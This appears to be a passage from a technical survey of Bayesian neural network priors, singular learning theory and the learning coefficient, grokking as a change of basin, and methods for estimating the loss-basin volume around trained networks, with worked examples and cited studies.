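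Networks with similar accuracy can still compute different functions. Even under a single prior, one sampling run on CIFAR-10 agreed with the combined predictions of two others on only 94% of test images. The prior's width also does matter in some networks, such as the deep tanh networks of Mingard and colleagues, where a larger weight variance weakened the simplicity bias and harmed generalization.

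To look for better priors, Fortuin and colleagues trained networks with SGD and no weight penalty, then examined the weights. The weights differed from independent Gaussians in two ways. In fully connected networks, they had heavy tails, close to a Laplace distribution. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, weights at neighboring positions within a filter were correlated. In maximum-entropy terms, the first finding suggests constraining the mean of $|w|$ instead of the mean of $w^2$, and the second suggests adding constraints on correlations.

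They then used these patterns as priors. For the filters, they used a Gaussian in which the correlation between two weights falls as $e^{-d}$ with their distance $d$ in pixels, so it is 0.37 for adjacent positions and 0.06 for opposite corners of a 3 × 3 filter. The results depended on the architecture:

- In fully connected networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST (a set of clothing images), heavy-tailed priors lowered the test error at $T = 1$ and removed or even reversed the cold-posterior effect. This is good evidence that the Gaussian prior had caused it there.
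- In convolutional networks on the same data, all the priors performed about equally well at $T = 1$. Heavy-tailed priors removed the effect only because they made the cold posteriors worse.
- In ResNets on CIFAR-10, the correlated prior improved accuracy, but more so at low temperatures, so the cold-posterior effect grew.

A smaller cold-posterior effect is therefore not a reliable sign of a better prior. Fortuin and colleagues do not expect any one prior to suit all architectures and tasks. Heavy-tailed priors gave little or no benefit on standard regression data sets.

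### How weights can follow the prior while the function stays fixed

Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, explain why weights can resemble the prior even when the data determine the function. Their simplest example is a linear network with one input and $M$ hidden units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} u_m v_m\,x = \beta x.$$

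The network has $2M$ weights, but its output depends only on the slope $\beta$. As in a ReLU network, a Gaussian prior breaks the rescaling symmetry in favor of balanced weights. With one hidden unit,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(u^2 + v^2) \ge |uv| = |\beta|,$$

and the two sides are equal only when $|u| = |v|$. For a slope of 4, the setting (2, 2) has a squared length of 8 and (4, 1) has 17, so a standard Gaussian prior gives the balanced setting about 90 times the density.

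With more hidden units, the prior balances the two weights of each unit but does not determine how much each unit contributes to the slope. Rotating the vectors $u$ and $v$ together changes neither the slope nor the total length. The weight settings with the least total length for a given slope therefore form a continuous surface, on which $u$ can point in any direction and all points have the same posterior density.

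Kobialka and colleagues show that, when the data fix the slope, each weight has mean zero and a variance that approaches the prior's as $M$ grows. The covariance between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights is $\beta/M$. For a slope of exactly 1 and a standard Gaussian prior, the exact values are:

| Hidden units $M$ | Variance of each weight | Covariance of $u_m$ and $v_m$ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
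| 1 | 1.43 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With 100 hidden units, the posterior of a single weight is nearly indistinguishable from its prior. The data still determine the function completely, through very small correlations that add up over the 100 units.

Doubling the prior's standard deviation $\tau$ in this network roughly doubles the spread of every weight without changing the slope. The prior can influence the function only if the data leave the slope uncertain. Before any data, the slope has a standard deviation of $\tau^2\sqrt{M}$, which for 100 units rises from 10 to 40 when $\tau$ doubles from 1 to 2. If the data determine the slope to within 0.1, this increase has almost no effect on the function.

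### Splitting units in ReLU networks

ReLU networks can similarly divide one unit's output among several units. Kobialka and colleagues start from a two-layer network that fits the data with the fewest units and the smallest squared length of the weight vector. A wider network can replace one of its hidden units with $k$ copies, multiplying the incoming and outgoing weights of copy $m$ by $\sqrt{\rho_m}$, where the shares $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_k$ add up to 1. Copy $m$ then produces a fraction $\rho_m$ of the original unit's output and has the same fraction of its squared length. Dividing a unit this way doesn't change the function, the loss or the prior density.

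Since all divisions have equal density, the probability of each depends on how much volume surrounds it. Kobialka and colleagues find that the shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for fractions that add up to 1. Small values of its parameter favor lopsided divisions, and large values favor equal ones. They obtain a parameter of 1/2 on the surface of minimum-length solutions and $(p+1)/2$ in a thin tube around it, where $p$ is the number of inputs. With two copies and eight inputs, the probability that one copy has more than 90% of the squared length is 41% on the surface and 0.3% in the tube.

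The second value is doubtful. In its derivation, the space around each copy grows with the copy's length, but Kobialka and colleagues define the tube with the same width everywhere. For such a tube, the value again approaches 1/2 as the tube gets thinner.

The Dirichlet result also applies only near the minimum-length solutions, so it supports conclusions about the posterior only if the posterior has substantial probability there. This condition fails badly in the linear network with 100 hidden units, a slope of 1 and a standard Gaussian prior, where the minimum squared length is 2 but the posterior average is about 198. The result is therefore more informative about solutions that minimize a penalized loss than about typical posterior samples.

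Another of their results holds for the whole posterior. Let layer $l$ have $d_l$ weights $W_l$ with prior variance $\tau_l^2$. In a ReLU network of any depth without bias terms, the quantity

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert W_l\rVert^2}{\tau_l^2} - d_l$$

is the same for every layer. The prior alone would make it zero, so whatever the data add to or subtract from the expected squared length, measured in units of the prior variance, is equal across layers.

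Kobialka and colleagues compared this theory with unusually large samples. For a network with four hidden layers of 16 units, they drew 10 million posterior samples from 10,000 independent runs on a data set of airfoil noise measurements, and 8 million from 8,000 runs on a radar classification task. The distributions of weights in the middle layers closely resembled the Gaussian prior. Those in the first and last layers often had several peaks or were much narrower. In a network too small to have redundant weights, the peaks were clearly separated.

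The networks still learned from the data despite the resemblance to the prior. On the radar task, a single sampling run classified 94.4% of test cases correctly, compared with 91.5% for an ensemble of 8,000 conventionally trained networks. On the airfoil data, the weights also kept an intricate pattern of correlations. Averaging over more runs improved the predictions quickly for the first 10 to 20 runs and slowly after that, so describing the predictions took far fewer runs than mapping the distribution of the weights.

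### Where the prior still affects predictions

Some changes to the weights, such as rescaling a unit or splitting it into copies, preserve the function everywhere, while others preserve the outputs only on the training examples. Kobialka and colleagues' local analysis covers both. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the weights. A small step along any direction $v$ with $Jv = 0$ leaves the training outputs unchanged to first order, though it may change the output for a new input. Under the quadratic approximation, the posterior variance along $v$ equals the prior variance $\tau^2$.

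In the six-weight network, the last part of the path from setting A to setting B follows such a direction, and only $a_2$ changes along it. With the other weights held fixed, the posterior of $a_2$ equals its prior, and the prediction at $x = 3$ is $3 + a_2$. Doubling the prior's standard deviation therefore doubles the uncertainty of that prediction and doesn't affect predictions at the training points.

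Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, looked for such differences in two-layer networks. They drew 200,000 random settings of the inner weights and used this finite list as the prior, so they could calculate the distribution of predictions exactly. With 10 inputs, up to 98% of the settings contributed appreciably to the posterior for some network and training-set sizes. With more inputs, a single setting often dominated when the number of training examples was close to the number of hidden units.

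Fisher and Marzouk then constructed 1,000 settings of the inner weights with identical marginal likelihood, so the data favor none of them over the others. The settings still led to different predictions on new inputs. When the number of inputs, the number of hidden units and the amount of data grew in proportion, the spread of predictions did not shrink. Under such a prior, more data do not necessarily make a growing network's predictions more certain. However, they chose these settings using the training outputs, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how common it is under an ordinary Gaussian prior.

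For test data similar to the training data, changing the width or shape of a reasonable prior mostly moves the weights among settings that predict about equally well. The prior matters more where the training data don't determine the predictions, but changing its width doesn't always improve them. When Izmailov and colleagues added strong noise to MNIST test images, individual posterior samples were about 20% accurate, against nearly 60% for SGD. No prior width they tried closed the gap, but lowering the temperature did.

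### Priors on functions and priors from earlier tasks

Researchers who want to change a network's predictions can specify a prior on functions directly. Izmailov and colleagues cite a proposal by Tran and colleagues for a network prior inspired by Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Fortuin and colleagues describe another approach, from van der Wilk and colleagues, which handles data augmentation through the prior. It restricts the classifier to functions whose output stays the same when an image is altered by the augmentations, instead of counting the altered images as extra data. This constrains predictions on unseen images, whereas changing only the variance of the weights may not.

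Another option is to learn the prior from a different task. Practitioners often train a network on a large data set and use its weights as the starting point for a smaller task. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, instead turn the first task's posterior into a prior for the second. They fit a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ around the pretrained weights, widen it by a factor $c$, and add its negative logarithm to the new loss:

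$$nL_n(w) + \frac{1}{2c}(w-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(w-\mu).$$

A penalty based on a learned prior changes the loss landscape throughout training, while an initialization sets only the starting point. Suppose a linear model has pretrained weights (2, 0) and a new training example requires $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. Plain gradient descent changes both weights equally and ends at (1.5, −0.5). If the learned prior is centered on the pretrained weights and has nine times as much variance for $w_1$ as for $w_2$, a weak penalty based on it puts nine tenths of the correction on $w_1$, giving (1.1, −0.1). Both solutions fit the training example, but on the new input (1, 0) they predict 1.5 and 1.1.

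The factor $c$ is needed because a large first data set can make the prior too narrow for a different task. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues chose $c$ using held-out data from that task, and found that a prior that was too narrow did much more harm than one that was too wide.

The main experiments used image networks with priors learned from ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, a data set of images in 100 classes, a prior with the full learned covariance consistently beat one with the same mean but equal variance in every direction, so the shape of the pretrained basin was useful as well as its location. Learned priors also improved results with SGD alone, without averaging over posterior samples.

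Learned priors brought modest gains on PASCAL VOC 2012, where the task is to label every pixel of an image. The standard score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, was 73.17 for ordinary transfer with a ResNet-50 and 73.16 for posterior sampling without a learned prior. Sampling with a prior learned from labeled images scored 73.72, and a prior learned without labels scored 74.15. In the classification experiments, learned priors helped most with intermediate amounts of new data. With more data, the methods' results became more similar, though a significant gap remained.

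## Solutions with flat directions and the learning coefficient

The weights of a network can usually move in some directions without any loss of fit, so the best solutions tend to form connected curves or surfaces instead of isolated points. Each training output the network must match puts one equation on the weights. With 10,000 weights and 1,000 training outputs, the exact solutions typically form a surface of 9,000 dimensions. Other flat directions, such as rescaling a ReLU unit, remain no matter how much data there is. Levine (2026) gives another example in *Math for AI Safety*, where a hidden unit's incoming weights can take any values if all its outgoing weights are zero.

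The loss has no curvature along such a surface, so the quadratic formula for local evidence gives infinity, as it did for the one-unit ReLU network. Leaving the flat directions out of the formula fixes this only if the surface is smooth and the loss has positive curvature in every direction away from it. Where two surfaces cross, or where the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic, curvature doesn't determine how much volume lies near the minimum.

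Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry, works with the volume itself. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), Watanabe calls a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix has no zero eigenvalues. All other models, including neural networks, are singular.

### Volume near a degenerate minimum

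Let $L(w)$ be the expected loss on new data from the same source, which the training loss $L_n(w)$ approaches as examples accumulate. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior mass of the weights near a minimum whose expected loss exceeds the minimum by less than $\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. (From here on, $\lambda$ no longer denotes the L2 coefficient.) With a smaller $\lambda$, the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens. When $m = 1$, halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. As Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, $\lambda$ is then the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights with half the error.

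Levine compares a regular and a singular loss, and the difference is easy to see with two weights $a$ and $b$ between −1 and 1. The region where $a^2 + b^2 \le \varepsilon$ is a disk of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 1$. The loss $a^2b^2$ is zero on both axes, and the region around them has area

$$4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

so $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $m = 2$.

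| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Area for $a^2 + b^2$ | Area for $a^2b^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.03 |

The whole square has an area of 4. From the second row to the third, the first area shrinks by a factor of 100, and the second area by a factor of only about 7.

In a regular model with $d$ weights, $\lambda = d/2$, so $2\lambda$ acts as a count of constrained directions. Counting nonzero curvatures can give a lower number. For the loss $a^2b^2$, every second derivative is zero at the origin, so the curvature count is 0, but $2\lambda = 1$. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that the number of nonzero curvatures at a local minimum never exceeds $2\lambda$, provided the loss is an analytic function of the weights, meaning it has a convergent power series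 around every point.

To calculate $\lambda$ exactly, one changes coordinates until the loss is a product of powers, $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$, times a positive factor. If the prior and the volume element together are proportional to $|u_1|^{h_1}\cdots|u_d|^{h_d}$ in these coordinates, then

$$\lambda = \min_j \frac{h_j + 1}{2k_j},$$

where the minimum also runs over all the coordinate patches needed to cover the solutions. For $a^2 + b^2$, setting $a = u$ and $b = uv$ turns the loss into $u^2(1 + v^2)$ and multiplies the area element by $|u|$. This gives $k = 1$, $h = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, as before. Watanabe also works through a small neural network with three weights and an expected loss of $(ab + c)^2 + a^2b^4$. Its coefficient is 3/4, half that of a regular model with three weights.

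Suitable coordinates always exist for an analytic loss, but finding them is hard. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), mathematicians have exact values of the learning coefficient for deep linear networks and a few other models, but only upper bounds for many networks with one hidden layer.

The coefficient avoids the problem that Dinh and colleagues found with sharpness. Near a given point, a smooth and invertible change of coordinates multiplies volume by a factor between two positive constants. This rescaling can change $c$, but Lau and colleagues show that it cannot change $\lambda$ or $m$.

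### Fit against complexity as data accumulate

The free energy of a basin is minus the logarithm of its local evidence, so a lower free energy means a larger share of the posterior. Because the likelihood contains the factor $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, most of the integral comes from weights whose excess loss is around $1/n$ or less. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/n$ in the volume formula suggests the result that Watanabe proves:

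$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n + R_n.$$

Here $w_0$ minimizes the expected loss, and the random remainder $R_n$ does not grow with $n$. In a regular model the second term is $\tfrac{d}{2}\ln n$, which matches MacKay's estimate of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln n$ for each constrained direction.

The theorem requires the weights to lie in a bounded region and the log-likelihood to be an analytic function of them, a condition that ReLU networks do not satisfy in general. All the best-fitting weights must also make the same predictions, and near them the log-likelihood ratio must not vary too much across examples relative to its mean. The last two conditions hold if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable they are for real data. To apply the formula to a single basin, they also require $w_0$ to be at least as degenerate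 as any equally good solution nearby.

When the model can represent the true distribution, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ also controls generalization. Levine gives the expected error of predictions averaged over the posterior as approximately $\lambda/n$ for $n$ training examples, measured as relative entropy from the true distribution. With $\lambda = 50$ and 10,000 examples, the expected error is about 0.005.

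The formula implies that the most probable basin can change as data accumulate. Suppose basin A has zero excess loss and $\lambda = 50$, while basin B has an excess loss of 0.01 and $\lambda = 20$. Ignoring the smaller terms, B has a penalty of $0.01n$ for its worse fit, and A has an extra penalty of $30\ln n$ for its greater complexity.

| Examples $n$ | B's extra cost | A's extra cost | More probable basin |
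|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 207 | B |
| 10,000 | 100 | 276 | B |
| 31,000 | 310 | 310 | about equal |
| 40,000 | 400 | 318 | A |

B's lead over A grows until there are 3,000 examples and then shrinks. The switch to A is abrupt. B is still about 10,000 times as probable as A at 30,000 examples, but at 32,000 A is about 6,600 times as probable as B. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) compares such jumps to phase transitions in physics.

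If both basins fit equally well, B is favored from the start and there is no switch. Each doubling of the data multiplies B's odds by $2^{30}$, or about a billion.

### Where the prior enters

A smooth prior that is positive at the solution adds a constant to the free energy, set by the prior's density there. Because this constant does not grow with the number of examples, enough data will outweigh it. Making the prior density 1,000 times as high in basin A would make the switch happen fewer than 800 examples earlier, out of 31,000.

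For a large network, however, the prior's constant term can exceed the other terms. Suppose a network has a million weights and 50,000 training examples, and the average squared weight is lower in one basin than in another by a tenth of the prior variance. A Gaussian prior then favors the first basin by 50,000 in log density. To offset this, the second basin would need a $\lambda$ about 4,600 lower. The prior's contribution becomes negligible only if the data keep growing while the network stays the same size.

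A prior that vanishes or diverges at the solution changes $\lambda$ itself. Let the loss be $w^2$ for a single weight between −1 and 1, with a prior density of $\tfrac{h+1}{2}|w|^h$. The excess loss is below $\varepsilon$ when $|w| < \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which has prior mass

$$V(\varepsilon) = \int_{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}}^{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} \frac{h+1}{2}\,|w|^h\,dw = \varepsilon^{(h+1)/2}.$$

So $\lambda = (h+1)/2$. The power $h$ must be greater than −1 for the total probability to be finite.

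| Prior density near $w = 0$ | $\lambda$ | Prior mass with loss below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| diverges as $\lvert w\rvert^{-1/2}$ | 1/4 | 0.1 |
| constant | 1/2 | 0.01 |
| vanishes as $\lvert w\rvert$ | 1 | 0.0001 |
| vanishes as $w^2$ | 3/2 | 0.000001 |

Compared with a constant density, a prior like the last one adds $\ln n$ to the free energy, so its effect on the odds grows with the sample size.

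Singular geometry and a diverging prior can be two descriptions of the same thing. Suppose the correct slope is zero in the two-layer linear network $f(x) = u_2u_1x$. In terms of the weights, the prior is Gaussian and the loss is proportional to $u_1^2u_2^2$, so $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $m = 2$. In terms of the slope $w = u_1u_2$, the loss is quadratic, but the implied prior diverges as $-\ln|w|$ at zero. The volume has the same extra logarithm in both descriptions. It comes from the crossing of the valleys $u_1 = 0$ and $u_2 = 0$ when we use the weights, and from the prior when we use the slope.

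A fixed L2 coefficient implies a prior that narrows as data accumulate. The penalty grows in proportion to $n$, so it acts as part of the loss. Adding an L2 penalty to $a^2b^2$, for example, leaves a single minimum at the origin, with positive curvature in both directions, and raises $\lambda$ from 1/2 to 1.

Nor does a low coefficient guarantee a simple function. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight between 0 and 1,

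$$f(x, w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x),$$

where $f_1$ is a simple function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. If $f_1$ is correct, $\lambda = 1/2$; if $f_2$ is correct, $\lambda = 1/16$. Under a uniform prior, and with the two functions differing by 1 in mean square, 56% of the weights compute $f_2$ with a squared error below 0.0001. Only 0.13% come that close to $f_1$. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived and suspect that real networks are different, but they do not prove it.

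### Estimating the coefficient in a trained network

Lau and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ by perturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises. If volume grows as $\varepsilon^\lambda$, a sampler that weights each setting by $e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}$ finds a mean excess loss of about $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives the estimate

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left[\,\mathbb{E}_\beta L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\right], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\ln n},$$

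where $w^*$ is the trained setting. With 50,000 examples, $n\beta$ is about 4,600, so a mean rise of 0.02 in the loss gives an estimate of 92. The value of $\beta$ comes from Watanabe, who proved that the average of $nL_n(w)$ under this flattened posterior matches the free energy up to and including the $\lambda\ln n$ term.

Lau and colleagues keep the samples near $w^*$ by adding a Gaussian restraint, $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2$. They draw the samples with a form of Langevin dynamics that computes gradients from small batches, so each sample takes about as much computation as one step of SGD. They conjecture that the restraint leaves the coefficient unchanged under suitable conditions on $\gamma$.

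The estimates agreed closely with the exact values in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, including at minima that SGD found. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that samplers with adaptive step sizes do even better on such networks. The exact value is not known for ResNet18, an image classifier, so only comparisons between estimates are meaningful. When Lau and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with lower coefficients and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs.

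The estimate depends on a scale, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out for the size of the neighborhood. In a quadratic basin, a direction with curvature $h$ should contribute 1/2, but with the restraint it contributes

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}.$$

Directions with curvature far below $\gamma/(n\beta)$ therefore look flat. This probably explains a result in Lakkapragada (2025), *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. Polynomial regression is a regular model, so its learning coefficient should be half the number of parameters, but the estimates were lower, especially on narrower input intervals. A polynomial's values on any interval determine it completely, so the cause can't be that different polynomials agree on a restricted interval, as Lakkapragada suggests. With 500 examples and $\gamma = 1$, a direction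 needs a curvature of about 1/80 to count for half its proper value. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean square of $x^4$ is about 0.0004, so the coefficients of higher powers add little to the estimate. Researchers can also estimate a basin's volume directly at a tolerance of their choice, which avoids treating a finite measurement as a limit.

### Grokking as a change of basin

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does badly on new data for a long time, then abruptly improves. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a move from a memorizing basin with a higher learning coefficient to a generalizing basin with a lower one. Both basins have almost no training loss. In this account, the posterior gives more probability to the generalizing basin, and the optimizer's dynamics determine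 when training reaches it.

Their networks learned to add two numbers modulo a prime $p$, using one layer of $K$ hidden units that square their inputs. In the main experiment, with $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, they trained networks from 100 random seeds and estimated the learning coefficient from the training data alone. During the delay, the coefficient rose to a peak and then fell, while training accuracy barely changed and validation accuracy rose sharply. The sum of the curvatures followed a similar path until the networks had generalized, but then increased while the coefficient kept falling, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

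The fall in the learning coefficient fits the basin account. A preference for low coefficients does not explain the earlier rise unless the training loss was still falling enough to compensate.

Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for the learning coefficient of both kinds of solution, but the evidence that the generalizing basin has the lower coefficient comes from the measured curves. For the memorizing solution, the formula gives a coefficient between $\tfrac{1}{2}p(2p-1)$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}pK$, or about 2,800 to 27,000 in the main experiment. For a typical generalizing solution, the coefficient is higher, at $\tfrac{1}{2}K(3p-1)$, or about 81,000. The two results are not directly comparable, because the formula for the memorizing solution treats the first layer's weights as fixed. Cullen and colleagues also describe the generalizing figure as a reference value and note that a solution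 with fewer distinct active units would have a lower coefficient.

Free energy has been less successful at predicting when grokking happens. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53 and tested whether the delay before grokking depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of these networks, 168 grokked. The trend had the expected sign but explained little of the variation in the delay. In a second type of network, the sign of the trend depended on the method used to detect transitions.

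Grokking also differs from the crossover between basins A and B because the training set stays the same size. Adding examples would raise the loss of a memorizing solution, so the solution is not a minimum of the expected loss, and Watanabe's theorem does not cover it. Cullen and colleagues apply the learning coefficient to the loss landscape of a fixed data set. The volume formula still holds if this loss is analytic, but it describes sampling at ever lower temperatures rather than learning from ever more data.

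On a fixed data set, solutions that memorize and solutions that generalize can easily have the same learning coefficient $\lambda$. Suppose the loss is squared error and small weight changes can adjust every training output independently. Then, in suitable coordinates, the loss near any interpolating solution is a sum of one square per training output, so $\lambda$ is half the number of training outputs. The coefficient can differ only at solutions where some outputs cannot be adjusted independently. Among the other solutions, prior density and width determine which are favored.

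### Large-sample theory and networks trained by SGD

The main objection to applying these results to ordinary networks is that they describe the posterior, usually in the limit of infinite data, while practitioners train with SGD on finite data. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), which advocates singular learning theory for AI alignment, acknowledges that SGD does not necessarily find the weights with the highest posterior probability. Even an approximation to the posterior can have a different coefficient of $\ln n$ in singular models. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) reports this for variational Bayes, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution whose parts are independent.

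One consequence of a low coefficient does not depend on Bayesian inference. Muta and Imaizumi consider how many functions it takes to approximate, within a tolerance $\tau$, all the loss functions of networks near an optimal solution. They prove that the number is at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{C}{\tau - \rho}\right)^{2\lambda}$$

for constants $C$ and $\rho$. Such counts limit the gap between training and test error for any algorithm that ends in that neighborhood, and the bound does not explicitly contain the number of weights. However, it holds only for tolerances above $\rho$, and it does not show that SGD reaches a neighborhood with a low $\lambda$. For Langevin dynamics, Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, derives a candidate limit in which the weights drift towards more degenerate solutions.

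Trained networks show some of the patterns that the theory predicts. Elliott and colleagues extended the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning, where regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, takes the place of loss. They then trained an agent to find a goal on a grid, with the goal in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. Early in training, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. It later headed reliably for the top-left region, and finally learned to go straight to the goal. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimated learning coefficient rose. As in the crossover example, a simple solution gave way to a more accurate and complex one, but this happened over training steps instead of with increasing sample size.

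Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested this more directly by changing the learning coefficients and retraining. They used Li and colleagues' bracket task, in which a rule that counts brackets and a rule that checks their nesting fit the training data equally well. They measured how giving more weight to each training string would change each solution's coefficient, then created two new training sets by adding strings on which both rules agree.

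The first set added strings that were properly nested except for two extra closing brackets. These strings raised the learning coefficient of nesting models and barely changed that of counting models. All 100 networks trained on this set learned to count. Nesting is the correct rule, and on strings where the two rules disagree, these networks had a mean accuracy of 0.4%, compared with 31% for networks trained on the original data.

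Wang and Murfet intended the second set to raise the coefficient of counting models, but it lowered the coefficients of both kinds, with a larger drop for nesting models. Mean accuracy rose to 50%. In both cases, training shifted towards the rule whose coefficient had fallen relative to the other's. The added strings also change the gradients that SGD follows, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of posterior probability. Wang and Murfet treat the match between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis.

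## Measuring the volume around a trained network

The learning coefficient describes how fast a basin's volume shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens, but two basins with the same coefficient can differ greatly in size. Researchers therefore estimate the volume itself to compare solutions at a fixed tolerance.

### From distances to a volume

Huang and colleagues, in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, introduced the usual method for neural networks. For a trained network with $n$ weights, it has four steps:

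1. Pick a random direction in weight space, with all directions equally likely.
2. Move the weights along it until the training loss crosses a threshold, and record the distance $r$.
3. Repeat this for many directions and average $r^n$.
4. Multiply by $\omega_n$, the volume of an $n$-dimensional ball of radius 1.

$$V = \omega_n\,\mathbb{E}[r^n]$$

In two dimensions, each direction covers a thin wedge whose area is proportional to $r^2$, where $r$ is the radius in that direction, so averaging $\pi r^2$ over all directions gives the area of the region. In a network with $n$ weights, the volume scales with $r^n$ instead. With 270,000 weights, a basin whose radius is 9% larger in every direction has about $10^{10{,}000}$ times the volume.

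To test the volume hypothesis, Huang and colleagues needed solutions that fit the training data but generalize badly. They "poisoned" the loss by adding a term that rewards wrong answers on a separate set of examples. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, an ordinary and a poisoned network both classified every training image correctly, but their test accuracies were 97.1% and 28.2%. This comparison, with a loss threshold of 0.1 and 3,000 directions, produced the gap of at least 10,000 orders of magnitude between the volumes of good and bad basins. Test accuracy and volume both fell as they increased the share of poisoned examples.

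Huang and colleagues also found bad solutions close to the path of an ordinary training run. In the Swiss roll task, where a network classifies points on a spiral, they started poisoned training from many points along the run. Each time, it found a nearby solution with almost perfect training accuracy but test accuracy close to chance, compared with 98.5% at the end of the ordinary run.

They then designed a problem whose correct solution should have a small volume. Two classes of points formed rings separated by a very narrow gap, so a circular boundary between them would misclassify points after a slight change in the weights. SGD found irregular boundaries that stayed farther from most of the points instead of the circle.

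### Why the estimate is almost always too small

The average of $r^n$ is correct in principle, but a practical sample almost never includes the directions that contribute most to it. Suppose a region in 1,000 dimensions is an ellipsoid with a half-width of 1 along 500 axes and 10 along the other 500. Its true volume is $10^{500}$ times that of the unit ball. A random direction splits its squared length almost evenly between the narrow and the wide axes, so

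$$\frac{1}{r^2} \approx \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1^2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{10^2} = 0.505.$$

This gives $r \approx 1.41$, so $r^{1000} \approx 10^{148}$, which is 352 orders of magnitude too small. Most of the true average comes from directions with about 99% of their squared length along the wide axes, and the chance of drawing one is about 1 in $10^{350}$. More samples help very little. The longest distance in the sample dominates the average, which is typically about $10^{179}$ for a thousand directions and $10^{194}$ for a million.

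*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) shows that this happens whenever the widths vary a lot. It also shows that large overestimates are very unlikely, because the estimate cannot be negative and its average equals the true volume. The probability that it is too high by 100 orders of magnitude or more is at most 1 in $10^{100}$. The method therefore gives a lower bound for practical purposes, and if two versions of it disagree about the same region, the larger figure is almost certainly closer to the truth.

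For the same reason, we can learn little about volume from what happens in most directions. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) perturbed Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, and established with 99% confidence that the model's score on one benchmark stays unchanged in over 90% of directions, up to a certain size of perturbation. The remaining directions could still contain almost all of the volume.

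Physicists face this problem when they measure regions of attraction. Casiulis and Martiniani (2022) explain in *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes* that high-dimensional shapes have most of their volume in thin extensions far from the center. They instead use a random walk inside the region, tied to the center by a spring. When the spring is stiff, the walk covers only a small part of the region, whose volume is known. Loosening the spring in stages and comparing each stage with the last then gives the volume of the whole region. Because each step starts from a point inside the region, the walk can follow the thin parts. Scherlis and Belrose suggest using Langevin dynamics in a similar way to check estimates for neural networks, though it would be much slower.

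### Importance sampling, a Gaussian measure and a threshold on behavior

Scherlis and Belrose instead keep the original method and add importance sampling, which samples flatter directions more often and corrects for the oversampling. They multiply each random direction $u$ by a matrix $P$ with determinant 1, measure the distance $r$ along $v = Pu$, and average $(r/\lVert v\rVert)^n$. In the ellipsoid example, if $P$ stretches the wide axes ten times as much as the narrow ones, the estimate from any single direction equals the exact volume.

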